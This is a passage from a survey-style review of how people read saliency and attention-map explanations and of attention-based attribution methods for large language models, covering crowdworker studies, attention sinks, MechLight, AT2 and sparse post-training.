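Very few recent studies have tested attention maps with lay readers. The closest from 2025 or 2026 is Carvallo and colleagues' study, which involved five medical experts and did not measure whether the maps improved their work. Larger recent studies with members of the public, including those by Warren and colleagues and by Naveed and colleagues, tested written explanations or highlights from other methods. All the human tests of attention maps in this section used ordinary attention, which spreads some weight over every word or image region. The main evidence on how sparse and ordinary attention compare for human readers is still Treviso and Martins' word-cloud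 test, which had four annotators.

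## How lay readers misread highlighted words

People who label a text with highlights in view, or predict a model's answer from them, need to read the shading correctly. Two words with the same shade have the same score, so they should look equally important. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that they often don't, because people's ratings also depended on the length of the word, the other words in the sentence and how many saliency maps they had already seen.

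### Rating one word at a time

In the first of three studies, 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews. The words had red backgrounds, with a stronger red for a higher score. The instructions presented the shading as the explanation of a program that judged sentiment. Workers rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). Every character had the same width, so a word's coloured area was proportional to its length.

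Schuff and colleagues assigned the shades at random, and differently for each worker, instead of taking them from a model. A real explanation method might give long words higher scores because they tend to carry more meaning than words like "of", and a reader who rated long words higher would then just be reading the shading correctly. Random shading removes any such link between a word's length and its score.

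The second study repeated the test in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking program. The third returned to English reviews, with 60 new workers and real scores from Integrated Gradients. It also compared ordinary shading, shading with a correction, and bar charts, with 50 sentences for each.

A medium red has no correct rating, since one person might reasonably call it a 3 and another a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore asked what else moved the ratings when the shade stayed the same. They used an ordinal generalised additive mixed model (GAMM), which assumes that each rating comes from a hidden score:

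$$u = f_1(\text{shade}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{sentence}}$$

Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The $b$ terms allow for people who rate everything high and for unusual sentences. The full model also has terms for pairs of factors. Thresholds divide the hidden score into the seven ratings. In the first study, the thresholds were about two units apart, so a factor that adds two units to the score raises a typical rating by about one point.

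### What changed the ratings besides the shade

Shade had by far the largest effect, so people broadly understood the maps. In the first study, the test statistic, which measures how strongly the data support an effect, was 729 for shade, 4.2 for word length, and about 2 each for sentence length and repeated exposure. All four effects were statistically significant.

In English, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, which has longer words, they rose up to about 15 characters and then levelled off. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area. Their statistical model had separate terms for word frequency and sentiment, so rare or emotional words can't easily explain the rise.

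People gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. A long sentence shows more shades, and the researchers suggest that people hesitate to give a very high rating when they can't tell whether they have seen the darkest shade. The same red also seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. One worker explained a low rating for "Best" by pointing out that other words had deeper shades.

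Ratings also rose during the experiment. In English they were still rising at the 150th sentence, while in German they levelled off about halfway through. People may hold back at first to leave room on the scale for stronger cases. A visitor who sees only one attention map on a website cannot make this adjustment.

Workers' opinions of the words also influenced their ratings. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than nearly neutral words with the same shade. People seem to have partly judged what would matter to them, which is easier than judging what mattered to the model. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. That doubt is reasonable given how people read, but classifiers do sometimes rely on punctuation, and a map that shows this is useful only if the reader believes it.

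The published curves for word length, sentence length and exposure use the hidden scale, so they are hard to convert into rating points. The German study gives a clearer idea of how large some other effects are. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or between a fifth and a third of a rating point. Time expressions such as "today" added 1.70 units compared with punctuation of the same shade, or roughly one point. These distortions are modest on a seven-point scale, but they are large enough to reverse the order of two words with similar shades.

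### A replication, and the effect of neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the test with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 crowdworkers who saw random shading and 36 who saw shading from SHAP. The table shows which factors had a significant effect with ordinary shading in all five experiments.

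| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeated exposure | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Of these, only word length appeared every time. The evidence for sentence length is much weaker, since it did not recur in any of the last three experiments.

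Jacovi and colleagues asked a new question, whether the shading of one word changes how people read the words beside it. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", a reader rating the importance of "York" also sees the shading of "New", which belongs to the same phrase, and of "since", which doesn't. They looked for two opposite effects: assimilation, where a darker neighbour makes a word seem more important, and contrast, where it makes the word seem less important.

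When words were shaded at random, a left neighbour in the same phrase pulled a word's rating towards its own shade, so a dark "New" raised the rating of "York", at least when "York" had a medium shade. Neighbours outside the phrase pushed the rating away from their own shade. The researchers connect this with psychological work in which people tend to assimilate parts when they attend to the whole and contrast them when they attend to details.

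With SHAP shading, the only significant effect came from right neighbours in the same phrase, the one kind of neighbour that had shown no effect with random shading. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on one another, unlike random scores. Two of the three effects in the random experiment were also only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). It seems safe to conclude that neighbouring words can influence a reader, but designers cannot yet predict in which direction.

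### Two attempts to correct the readings

Schuff and colleagues tried to remove the distortions in their third study. Their first method adjusts the colours in advance. The statistical model from the first study predicts how important a word with shade $s$ will seem in its actual context $x$ and in a neutral reference context $x_{\text{ref}}$:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

If $b$ is positive, people will probably overrate the word, so the program lightens it slightly. If $b$ is negative, the program darkens it. Each change alters the ranks of the other words, so the program goes through the sentence repeatedly. In "many thanks 2scompany …", it lightened "thanks" and darkened everything else, including the dots.

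The second method replaces shading with bars in a separate strip. Every bar has a visible top and bottom and the same width, so a long word no longer gets more colour just because of its length.

| Factor with a significant effect | Ordinary shading | Corrected shading | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Repeated exposure | no | no | yes |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
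| Rank in the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |

Bars removed the effect of word length, as the researchers predicted. The researchers also expected bars to remove the effect of rank, because each bar shows its own minimum and maximum, but people still compared words with one another.

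The colour correction is harder to defend. Six factors had significant effects with corrected shading, compared with three with ordinary shading. Schuff and colleagues count the correction as a success against the effect of repeated exposure because the curve for exposure became flat, but exposure had no significant effect with ordinary shading in this study either. The choice of reference may partly explain the poor result, since the supposedly neutral context had a word of 24.6 characters, although the model had been fitted only to words of fewer than 20.

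Medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study found bars more effortful than a shaded background, rating their effort at 56.5 with bars and 42.4 with shading. Those bars lay under the words and varied in length, so the result applies only loosely to other bar designs, but people may be unwilling to use the display they read most accurately.

### Why this should apply to attention maps

None of these experiments used attention weights, but the results should partly carry over, because a red "excellent" looks the same to a reader whether its colour came from an attention head, a gradient or a random number generator. The effect of word length appeared with all three sources of shading tested, which suggests that it comes from how people read shaded words.

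Other effects may depend on how the shades are distributed. Random shading uses light, medium and dark reds equally often, whereas a sparse attention map is mostly white. The neighbour effects changed between random and SHAP shading, which suggests that such differences can matter. The sentences were also short, at most 11 words and punctuation marks in the first study, so the results may not hold for a review of several hundred words.

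Attention maps require developers to choose how to scale the colours, which random shading does not. The weights for a text sum to 1, so the average softmax weight in a 179-word review is under 0.006, and converting weights directly into colour would leave the display almost blank. Developers therefore have to stretch the scale. If they give the largest weight in each text the strongest red, a weight of 0.5 in one review and 0.1 in another can look identical. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this problem with SHAP by dividing every score in the study by the same number, which keeps shades comparable across sentences. Doing the same with attention weights would leave long texts pale.

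### Two equal words in a sparse map

Suppose a classifier with sparsemax attention labels the sentence "A dull script and a tiresome lead" as negative. It gives "dull" and "tiresome" equal weights of 0.5 and every other word a weight of zero. A heatmap of these weights highlights both words in the same red and leaves the rest of the sentence on a white background.

"Tiresome" has eight letters and "dull" has four, so the highlight on "tiresome" is twice as wide in a font with equal character widths. Based on the experiments, a typical reader would judge "tiresome" somewhat more important, although the two words have equal weights. Showing the weights as bars should remove this difference.

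Sparsity can't remove the effect of word length, because the shaded words still differ in length. It might reduce the effect of rank, since fewer shades draw the reader's attention. It might also lead readers to overrate the shaded words. If they judge a shade against the others in the sentence, they could mistake a medium red for the maximum when nothing darker is nearby. Nobody has tested either possibility with sparse maps.

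### Less to read, but perhaps not less work

The usual argument for sparsity is that short explanations take less effort. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues measured that effort for lists of rules in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). Crowdworkers read rules about an imaginary alien, such as which foods it likes in which weather, and checked whether a recommended meal followed from them. A second version used symptoms and medicines. The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments, two of which compared lists of two, six and ten lines.

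Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to a correct answer about food and 3.3 seconds to one about medicine, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Each line also lowered satisfaction by 0.17 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. Accuracy fell by 9 to 14 percentage points between two lines and ten if the reported coefficients are changes in probability, as the accompanying p-values imply, although Narayanan and colleagues describe the effect as small.

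Length slowed readers, and so did new concepts. Each new concept the rules introduced, such as a definition of "windy", added 8.4 seconds in the food version and 4.6 seconds in the medical one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) likewise found that new concepts slowed people most, followed by length, and that repeated terms made relatively little difference.

These results favour short explanations in general, but removing the shading from a word doesn't reduce the amount of reading the way removing a rule does. The word stays on the page, and a careful reader still has to read the whole review. Sparsity saves time only if people skip the unshaded words, which they shouldn't do if those words matter.

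A display can instead hide everything it doesn't mark. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with a rationalizer that could select any chosen share of a film review. They replaced the other words with dots and asked crowdworkers to guess the sentiment. The 110 workers judged extracts from 100 reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly.

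In Shen and colleagues' study, people were right 61% of the time when they saw the 10% of a review's words that the model selected, and 63% of the time when they saw a random 10%, so the model's selection gave them no advantage. With longer extracts, the model's selection became clearly better than random words, and the benefit of adding words began to level off at around 40% of the review. Treviso and Martins' readers had done far better with only five words. The difference could come from the selection, since Shen and colleagues' model tended to select runs of neighbouring words rather than scattered ones, or from the readers. Either way, an explanation with few words is not necessarily easy to use.

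### White words look unused

Some workers in Schuff and colleagues' study treated words without visible colour as ignored by the model. One gave a surname the lowest rating and commented, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". Another gave a punctuation mark a 1 because it had no colour around it. The researchers noticed that people distinguished sharply between very light shading and none, even though the underlying scores ran continuously from 0 to 1 and very low ones looked white.

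Sparse attention gives some words a weight of exactly zero, so a reader who concludes that a white word had no weight will be right. It is a mistake to conclude that the word also had no influence, because "not" in "not a good film" was white and still affected the model's output.

Sparse maps give readers many chances to make this mistake. In the sentence about the dull script, five of the seven words are white, and a long review might have hundreds. The evidence so far is a handful of comments, and the researchers did not count how often people reasoned this way. A caption such as "unshaded words may also have influenced the result" might help, but neither study tried one.

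### People prefer neat maps

Readers may welcome sparse maps whether or not they read them correctly. The best recent evidence on this comes from image maps made with gradients rather than attention. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed maps of 20 small pictures to 65 graduate students, who were not lay readers because they had at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each picture had maps from three models: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, which makes a model resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, and one with adversarial training and a step that smooths the model's internal features.

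| Students' rating (1 to 5) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The students called the ordinary maps noisy. Shown all three side by side, 58% found the smoothed map easiest to understand, compared with 27% for the adversarial map and 15% for the ordinary one. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the preference, because the two adversarially trained models had almost equally sparse maps. Some students complained that the unsmoothed adversarial maps were sharp but missed parts of the object. They seem to have wanted clean maps that also covered the object.

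The trust ratings are more worrying than the preference for cleaner maps, which were about as faithful as the noisy ones on these pictures, or slightly more so. The students trusted the classifications of the model with the cleaner maps more because its maps looked better, but it was about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the model with the noisy maps (80.8% compared with 90.9% on one of the two datasets). It resisted deliberate attacks much better, but the students had no information about either model's accuracy or resistance to attacks.

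A neat map can also be less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) compared two kinds of map for a network that recognises hand signs in photographs. The network has attention modules, but both kinds of map came from gradients. Grad-CAM marked the whole hand and a little of its surroundings, while a variant called Grad-CAM++ marked a compact area around the fingers.

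The researchers masked 200 test photographs, hiding each area more fully the less the map highlighted it. The network's confidence in its answer fell by 54% on average with the broad maps and by 97% with the sharp ones. This test disadvantages sharp maps because they hide more of the picture. But the broad maps also did better in two tests that used only the maps' ranking of the pixels. Confidence fell faster when the researchers deleted pixels in the broad maps' order, from most to least important, and recovered sooner when they restored pixels in that order. The network evidently used the whole hand, so the sharp map's patch on the fingers left out part of the evidence.

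Ahmed and Syfullah did not ask anyone which maps they preferred, but the students in Bhusal and colleagues' study disliked maps that left out parts of an object. People can notice when a map of a hand leaves out half of it. A film review has no comparable outline, so a reader who sees two words highlighted in red has little reason to suspect that a third is missing.

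## Tests of attention highlights in large language models

Most of the maps described so far explained a single output, such as the label of a film review. A large language model computes new attention weights for each word of its answer. Recent studies have tested whether highlights from these weights show where an answer came from.

### New maps for every word of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. For each new token, every attention head spreads its weight over the prompt and the words the model has already written. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads. An answer of 100 tokens therefore involves about 1.6 million sets of weights, whereas the encoder of the original transformer produced 48 for a sentence.

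Anyone who shows an attention map has to choose an output word as well as a head. Suppose a model reads an email and answers, "The meeting is on 4 May." The weights used to produce "4" might fall on the date in the email, while those used to produce "May" might fall mostly on the "4" that the model has just written. Averaging over the whole sentence gives a single map but mixes the two sets of weights.

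Much of the weight also goes to the first token, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, the first token received 52% of all attention. In many models this token is a hidden marker that the software adds before the user's text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Llama 3.1 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the marker in a typical prompt. The effect was stronger in larger models. In the version with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 78% in the version with 405 billion.

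A large weight on the first token usually adds very little to the result. Attention weights must sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to add, so the weight has to go somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value, the vector that attention averages, is much shorter than the values of other tokens. If the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.08. A word with a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.10.

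Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker and changes almost nothing. They argue that sinks limit how much deep networks mix information, which keeps the hidden states from becoming alike. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect through the model. The change affected other positions much more when they removed the start marker.

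### A short prompt and a puzzling map

Suppose a prompt falsely states that the capital of Afghanistan is Valletta, then asks for Afghanistan's capital. The model answers "Valletta", copying it from the prompt. A reader would expect the map to shade that word. The weights below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Barbero and colleagues found.

| Token | Weight | Weight after removing the start marker |
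|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | – |
| The | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Valletta | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| First full stop | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Question mark | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| All other tokens together | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the darkest shade stands for the largest weight, "Valletta" is almost white and the darkest shade falls on a marker the reader did not type. Removing the marker and rescaling makes "Valletta" the darkest word, but "The" is nearly as dark, and the punctuation is only a little lighter. A lay reader can't tell whether the model relied on "The" or whether the shading there means nothing.

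The prompt is a real example from *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026). The model copied "Valletta", but the explanation did not rank the word among its top five tokens. Sun and colleagues examined 50 such failures from each of four datasets. In the two datasets with short texts, the explanations highlighted punctuation, stock openings or common words such as "The" in about a third of the failures.

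### An attempt to steer attention towards function words

Shading on function words would be meaningful if those words helped the model carry information through a text. Dangal and Shakya tested this idea in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), counting articles, prepositions and punctuation marks as function words.

They first replaced function words in ordinary text and measured how much the model's probability for a later word fell. In OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, replacing the prepositions among the previous 60 tokens lowered that probability by 0.095, while replacing the same number of content words lowered it by 0.068. Prepositions seemed to matter more in that model, but GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not show the same pattern.

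If function words help because the model attends to them, more attention to them should help further. Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the scores of function words before softmax, in every head and layer:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried values of δ up to 2. The table gives the change in "degradation", their term for what a model loses as the distance between tokens grows. A positive number is an improvement.

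| Model | Number of runs | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect (at best +0.33) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse (up to −5.03) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 on average at 10–30 tokens, −0.3 at 40–90 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. Three of the four models showed no benefit, which is evidence against the simple idea that a model uses a word more when it gives that word more attention.

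The study has several weaknesses. Dangal and Shakya report that the bonus raised attention to function words by 16% to 24%, but these are relative increases in a small number. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They measured the increase only for words five tokens back, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 tokens or more.

The increase is also oddly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so attention to function words should at least double unless they already have more than 40% of the weight. The starting values are almost the same as the study's averages for all words five tokens back, so the check may have mixed function words with other words. If so, the bonus moved more attention than the reported figures show.

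It is also unclear how far the outcome measures behaviour. The paper's only formula for degradation compares attention at different distances, and it has none for the quality of predictions in this experiment. The result for LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from only two runs, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. They tested models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia text, and changed all the heads in the same way. Changing only a few heads might have had a different effect.

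A further experiment measured behaviour directly. Each trial presented four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of the facts. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya write that this difference is the opposite of what they would expect from fading attention, but in their own measurements attention faded more slowly in OPT-1.3B, the more successful model.

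Another of the same results fits their conclusion better. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention to individual words falls sharply over that distance. But at longer distances there was also more filler between the facts, which may have made the facts easier to tell apart.

Dangal and Shakya also inserted commas at likely clause boundaries, which harmed predictions less than inserting random words at random places. The comparison is imperfect because the commas and the random words went into different places. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma helps because it adds a position with its own hidden state, whereas the bonus only increases the weight on existing hidden states. That fits the example of "not a good film", where readers could not tell from the weight what the hidden state contained.

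### Prompts with a known source for the answer

Sun and colleagues built prompts for which they knew the source of the answer, so they did not have to settle what attention does in general. They first asked a model a question without any supporting text, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model might correctly answer "Newport" from memory. They then added a passage that put the club in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, because it had answered differently without it.

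In other prompts, a second passage put the club in Calgary, so the model's answer also showed which passage it had used. Further versions included an irrelevant passage, such as one about the headquarters of a wrestling company. Every passage contained one possible answer, so the researchers could check whether the highlights included that specific word. A map that leaves out "Ankara" is clearly incomplete, though the model also needs the club's name to connect the passage with the question.

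They tested five models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and compared four ways of scoring the words. Two were deletion, one token at a time, and Integrated Gradients. The other two display attention weights:

- Last-layer attention shows the weights of the head in the last layer that contributes most to the answer.
- MechLight, their own method, also shows the weights of one head, but chooses it from all layers.

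To choose its head, MechLight compares the model's answer with a rival answer:

$$S_h = W_{\text{answer}} \cdot r_h - W_{\text{rival}} \cdot r_h$$

Here $r_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the hidden state just before the answer, and $W_{\text{answer}}$ and $W_{\text{rival}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two words. The head with the largest $S_h$ does the most to raise the score of "Ankara" relative to "Newport". MechLight then displays that head's attention weights.

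Sun and colleagues used the mean reciprocal rank to measure how well each method found the answer word. This is the average, across prompts, of 1 divided by the word's rank. If the word ranks first, second and tenth in three prompts, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. The table gives results for passages that contradict the model's memory. The paper reports medians for some figures and means for others, so small differences may not be meaningful.

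| Method | One passage | Two passages |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 (median) | 0.526 (mean) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 (median) | 0.436 (mean) |
| Deletion | 0.175 (median) | – |
| Last-layer attention | 0.147 (mean) | 0.162 (mean) |

The best and worst methods both display ordinary attention weights from a single head. The difference between them comes from the choice of head, so the poor result for last-layer attention doesn't show that attention weights are useless in general. But the test gives MechLight an advantage by supplying the rival answer it needs for comparison. A real product would often lack one, because people who ask ordinary questions don't provide it.

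Even the best-scoring methods fail on many prompts. A method could get a mean reciprocal rank of 0.345 by putting the answer word first in a third of the prompts and far down the list in the rest. A lay reader could not tell the good maps from the bad ones.

The researchers also tested whether the five highest scores in a passage could be used to tell where the answer had come from. With one contradictory passage, the scores from deletion removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight removed about 17%, and the other two methods about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used. This test used only the sizes of the scores, so a person who could also see which word was shaded, such as "Ankara", might do better.

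### Longer texts and the order of passages

All four methods did worse with longer passages. On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with long texts, they struggled to put the answer word among the top ten. Its passages have an average length of 593, compared with 38 for the prompts about capitals. The paper doesn't give a unit, but it is probably characters, since the sentence about Valletta has 38. If so, the methods struggled with passages of only about 100 words, and people often give language models documents hundreds of times as long.

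The order of two long passages also affected the highlights. MechLight and last-layer attention tended to highlight the first passage more, even when the answer came from the second. Deletion and Integrated Gradients tended to highlight the second more, which was closer to the question. Swapping the passages did not remove either tendency. Sun and colleagues could not determine whether the models or the explanation methods caused them. A reader given two search results might therefore see the wrong one highlighted because it came first.

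The study also included an ordinary deletion test, which masks the highest-ranked words together. With single contradictory passages, last-layer attention had the best score of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B and the worst for Pythia-6.9B, on both datasets used for this test. A method can therefore do well on a deletion test and still be poor at finding the word the model copied.

Attention sinks may partly explain this. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed start marker, and removing the marker raised the model's prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Masking a heavily attended first token could likewise disrupt a model's calculation, so a map that ranked that token highest would get a good deletion score even if the token held no information about the answer.

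### Learning which heads to trust

Choosing one head for each answer is one way to use attention. Another is to learn in advance how much each head should count, as Fernandes and colleagues did with their student model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned these numbers from deletion. Their method, AT2, scores a part $s$ of the input as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

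where $a_h(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the learned number for that head. Suppose one head gives "Valletta" a weight of 0.60 and "The" 0.05, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.70. A plain average favours "The", by 0.375 to 0.31. If the learned numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, "Valletta" wins by 0.54 to 0.12.

To learn the numbers, the researchers ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, each time hiding a random half of the input tokens from every head. They recorded how likely the model still was to write the same sentence, then adjusted θ so that the scores of the remaining tokens predicted this probability. Training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but the same numbers then work for new answers.

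Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples. They removed the five highest-scoring parts of the input and measured how much less likely the answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random parts. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run the model at least 32 times for every answer, and better than gradients or averaged attention. It worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model. Averaged attention was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. For the reasoning model, AT2 traced final answers back to the model's written reasoning. Numbers learned from general instructions worked about as well as numbers learned for a particular task.

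These tests use the same kind of removal as the training, so they show that AT2 can predict the effects of removal, but not that it would find the copied word in Sun and colleagues' prompts. Hiding a random half of the tokens during training can reveal evidence that deleting one word at a time misses. For example, if a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", a quarter of the random removals hide both words, while single deletions always leave one of them.

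There is also some evidence that the scores are useful in practice. On questions that require facts from two passages among several distractors, the model's answers improved when the researchers kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked it again.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila instead trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict whether a person would mark a word as a reason for the label. ExpNet takes the attention weights between the word and the CLS token in BERT's last layer, in both directions. Mihaila trained it on two of three tasks (hate speech, sentiment and grammar) and tested it on the third. People had marked the training texts for hate speech. For sentiment and grammar, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts and people marked the test texts. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the human markings.

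| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of twelve other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Averaged last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet had the highest score on every task, but on grammar all twelve other methods did worse than random words. ExpNet's margin of error on grammar was 0.079, so its advantage over random words is uncertain. The comparison also favoured ExpNet because it could mark any number of words in each text, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number. On a measure based only on the ranking of words, ExpNet came first on sentiment but slightly behind some gradient methods on the other two tasks.

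*Learning to Explain* reports no deletion test, so there is no evidence about whether the marked words affected BERT's output. The training could hide a model's shortcuts. If a film-review classifier relies on "8/10" and people mark only words such as "superb", an explainer trained to copy people will learn to ignore heads that attend to the rating. Mihaila trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had labelled correctly, so the training also excluded the mistakes that users most need explained. He argues that agreement with people is a better standard than deletion for high-stakes uses, which conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human judgement to assess whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

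### What users of commercial models can see

Users of the main commercial models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can't see attention weights. The apps show text, sometimes with links to sources or a summary of the model's reasoning, and the developer interfaces don't return the weights either. Anyone who wants to see them has to run an open model such as Llama or Qwen.

Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be ready to display, because fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store the full set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 could recompute the weights it needed and score the input in less than half the time of a single run of the model. Computing time would therefore be a small obstacle for a company that wanted to offer highlights. Choosing heads whose weights show where an answer came from would be much harder.

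## Making a trained language model's attention sparse

Choosing among heads would be easier if most of a language model's attention weights were zero. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two models until more than 99% of their attention weights were exactly zero. Both models still predicted text almost as well as before, and the researchers could trace some of the models' outputs through far fewer parts. This helps specialists, but the benefit for lay readers is much less certain.

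### A gate on every link

In a language model, each attention head can link a token to itself and to every earlier token. Draye and colleagues put a gate on each of these links. An open gate (1) leaves the attention weight as it is, and a closed gate (0) replaces it with zero. The chance that the gate between positions $i$ and $j$ opens depends on the same query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ that produce the attention score:

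$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$\text{output} = \left[A \odot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V$$

A score of 0 gives the gate an even chance of opening. The table shows the calculation for the short film review, using invented scores. It uses GPT-2's key length of 64, so the softmax calculation starts by dividing each score by 8. The last column assumes that each gate takes its more likely position.

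| Word | Score | Chance that the gate opens | Softmax weight | Weight after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| acting | 4 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| slow | −4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 |
| start | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0 |

Sparsemax drops a word when other words score well above it, whereas a gate depends only on the word's own score. With gates, the remaining weights also don't have to add up to 1 (here they add up to 0.82), so a head with nothing useful to add can close all its gates. This seems to have removed most of the need for an attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from the sixth layer onwards.

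A word still has some influence when its gate is closed, because softmax runs before the gates. The score of "slow" still counts in the total that softmax divides by. If the reviewer had left out "slow" and the other scores had stayed the same, the weight of "superb" would have been 0.57 instead of 0.51.

### Closing gates without losing accuracy

Training penalises the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their chances of opening. For the four words above, that sum is 2.0. Closing every gate would reduce the penalty to almost nothing but ruin the model, so Draye and colleagues set a limit on how badly the model may predict:

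$$\min_\theta \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and θ stands for the model's parameters. CE is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and τ is the highest loss allowed. In practice, training adjusts the balance between the two aims as it goes:

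$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\theta \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau)\Big]$$

While the loss is above the limit, λ grows and training puts more weight on prediction. Once the loss falls below the limit, λ shrinks and more gates close. When one model's loss jumped after about 100,000 training steps, the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

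### A model that adds two-digit numbers

Draye and colleagues give a toy example of what sparse attention can reveal. They trained two small transformers, one ordinary and one sparse, to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers with one head per layer, and both gave correct sums. In the ordinary model, attention spread over almost all the positions, and the attention maps gave little idea of how the model worked.

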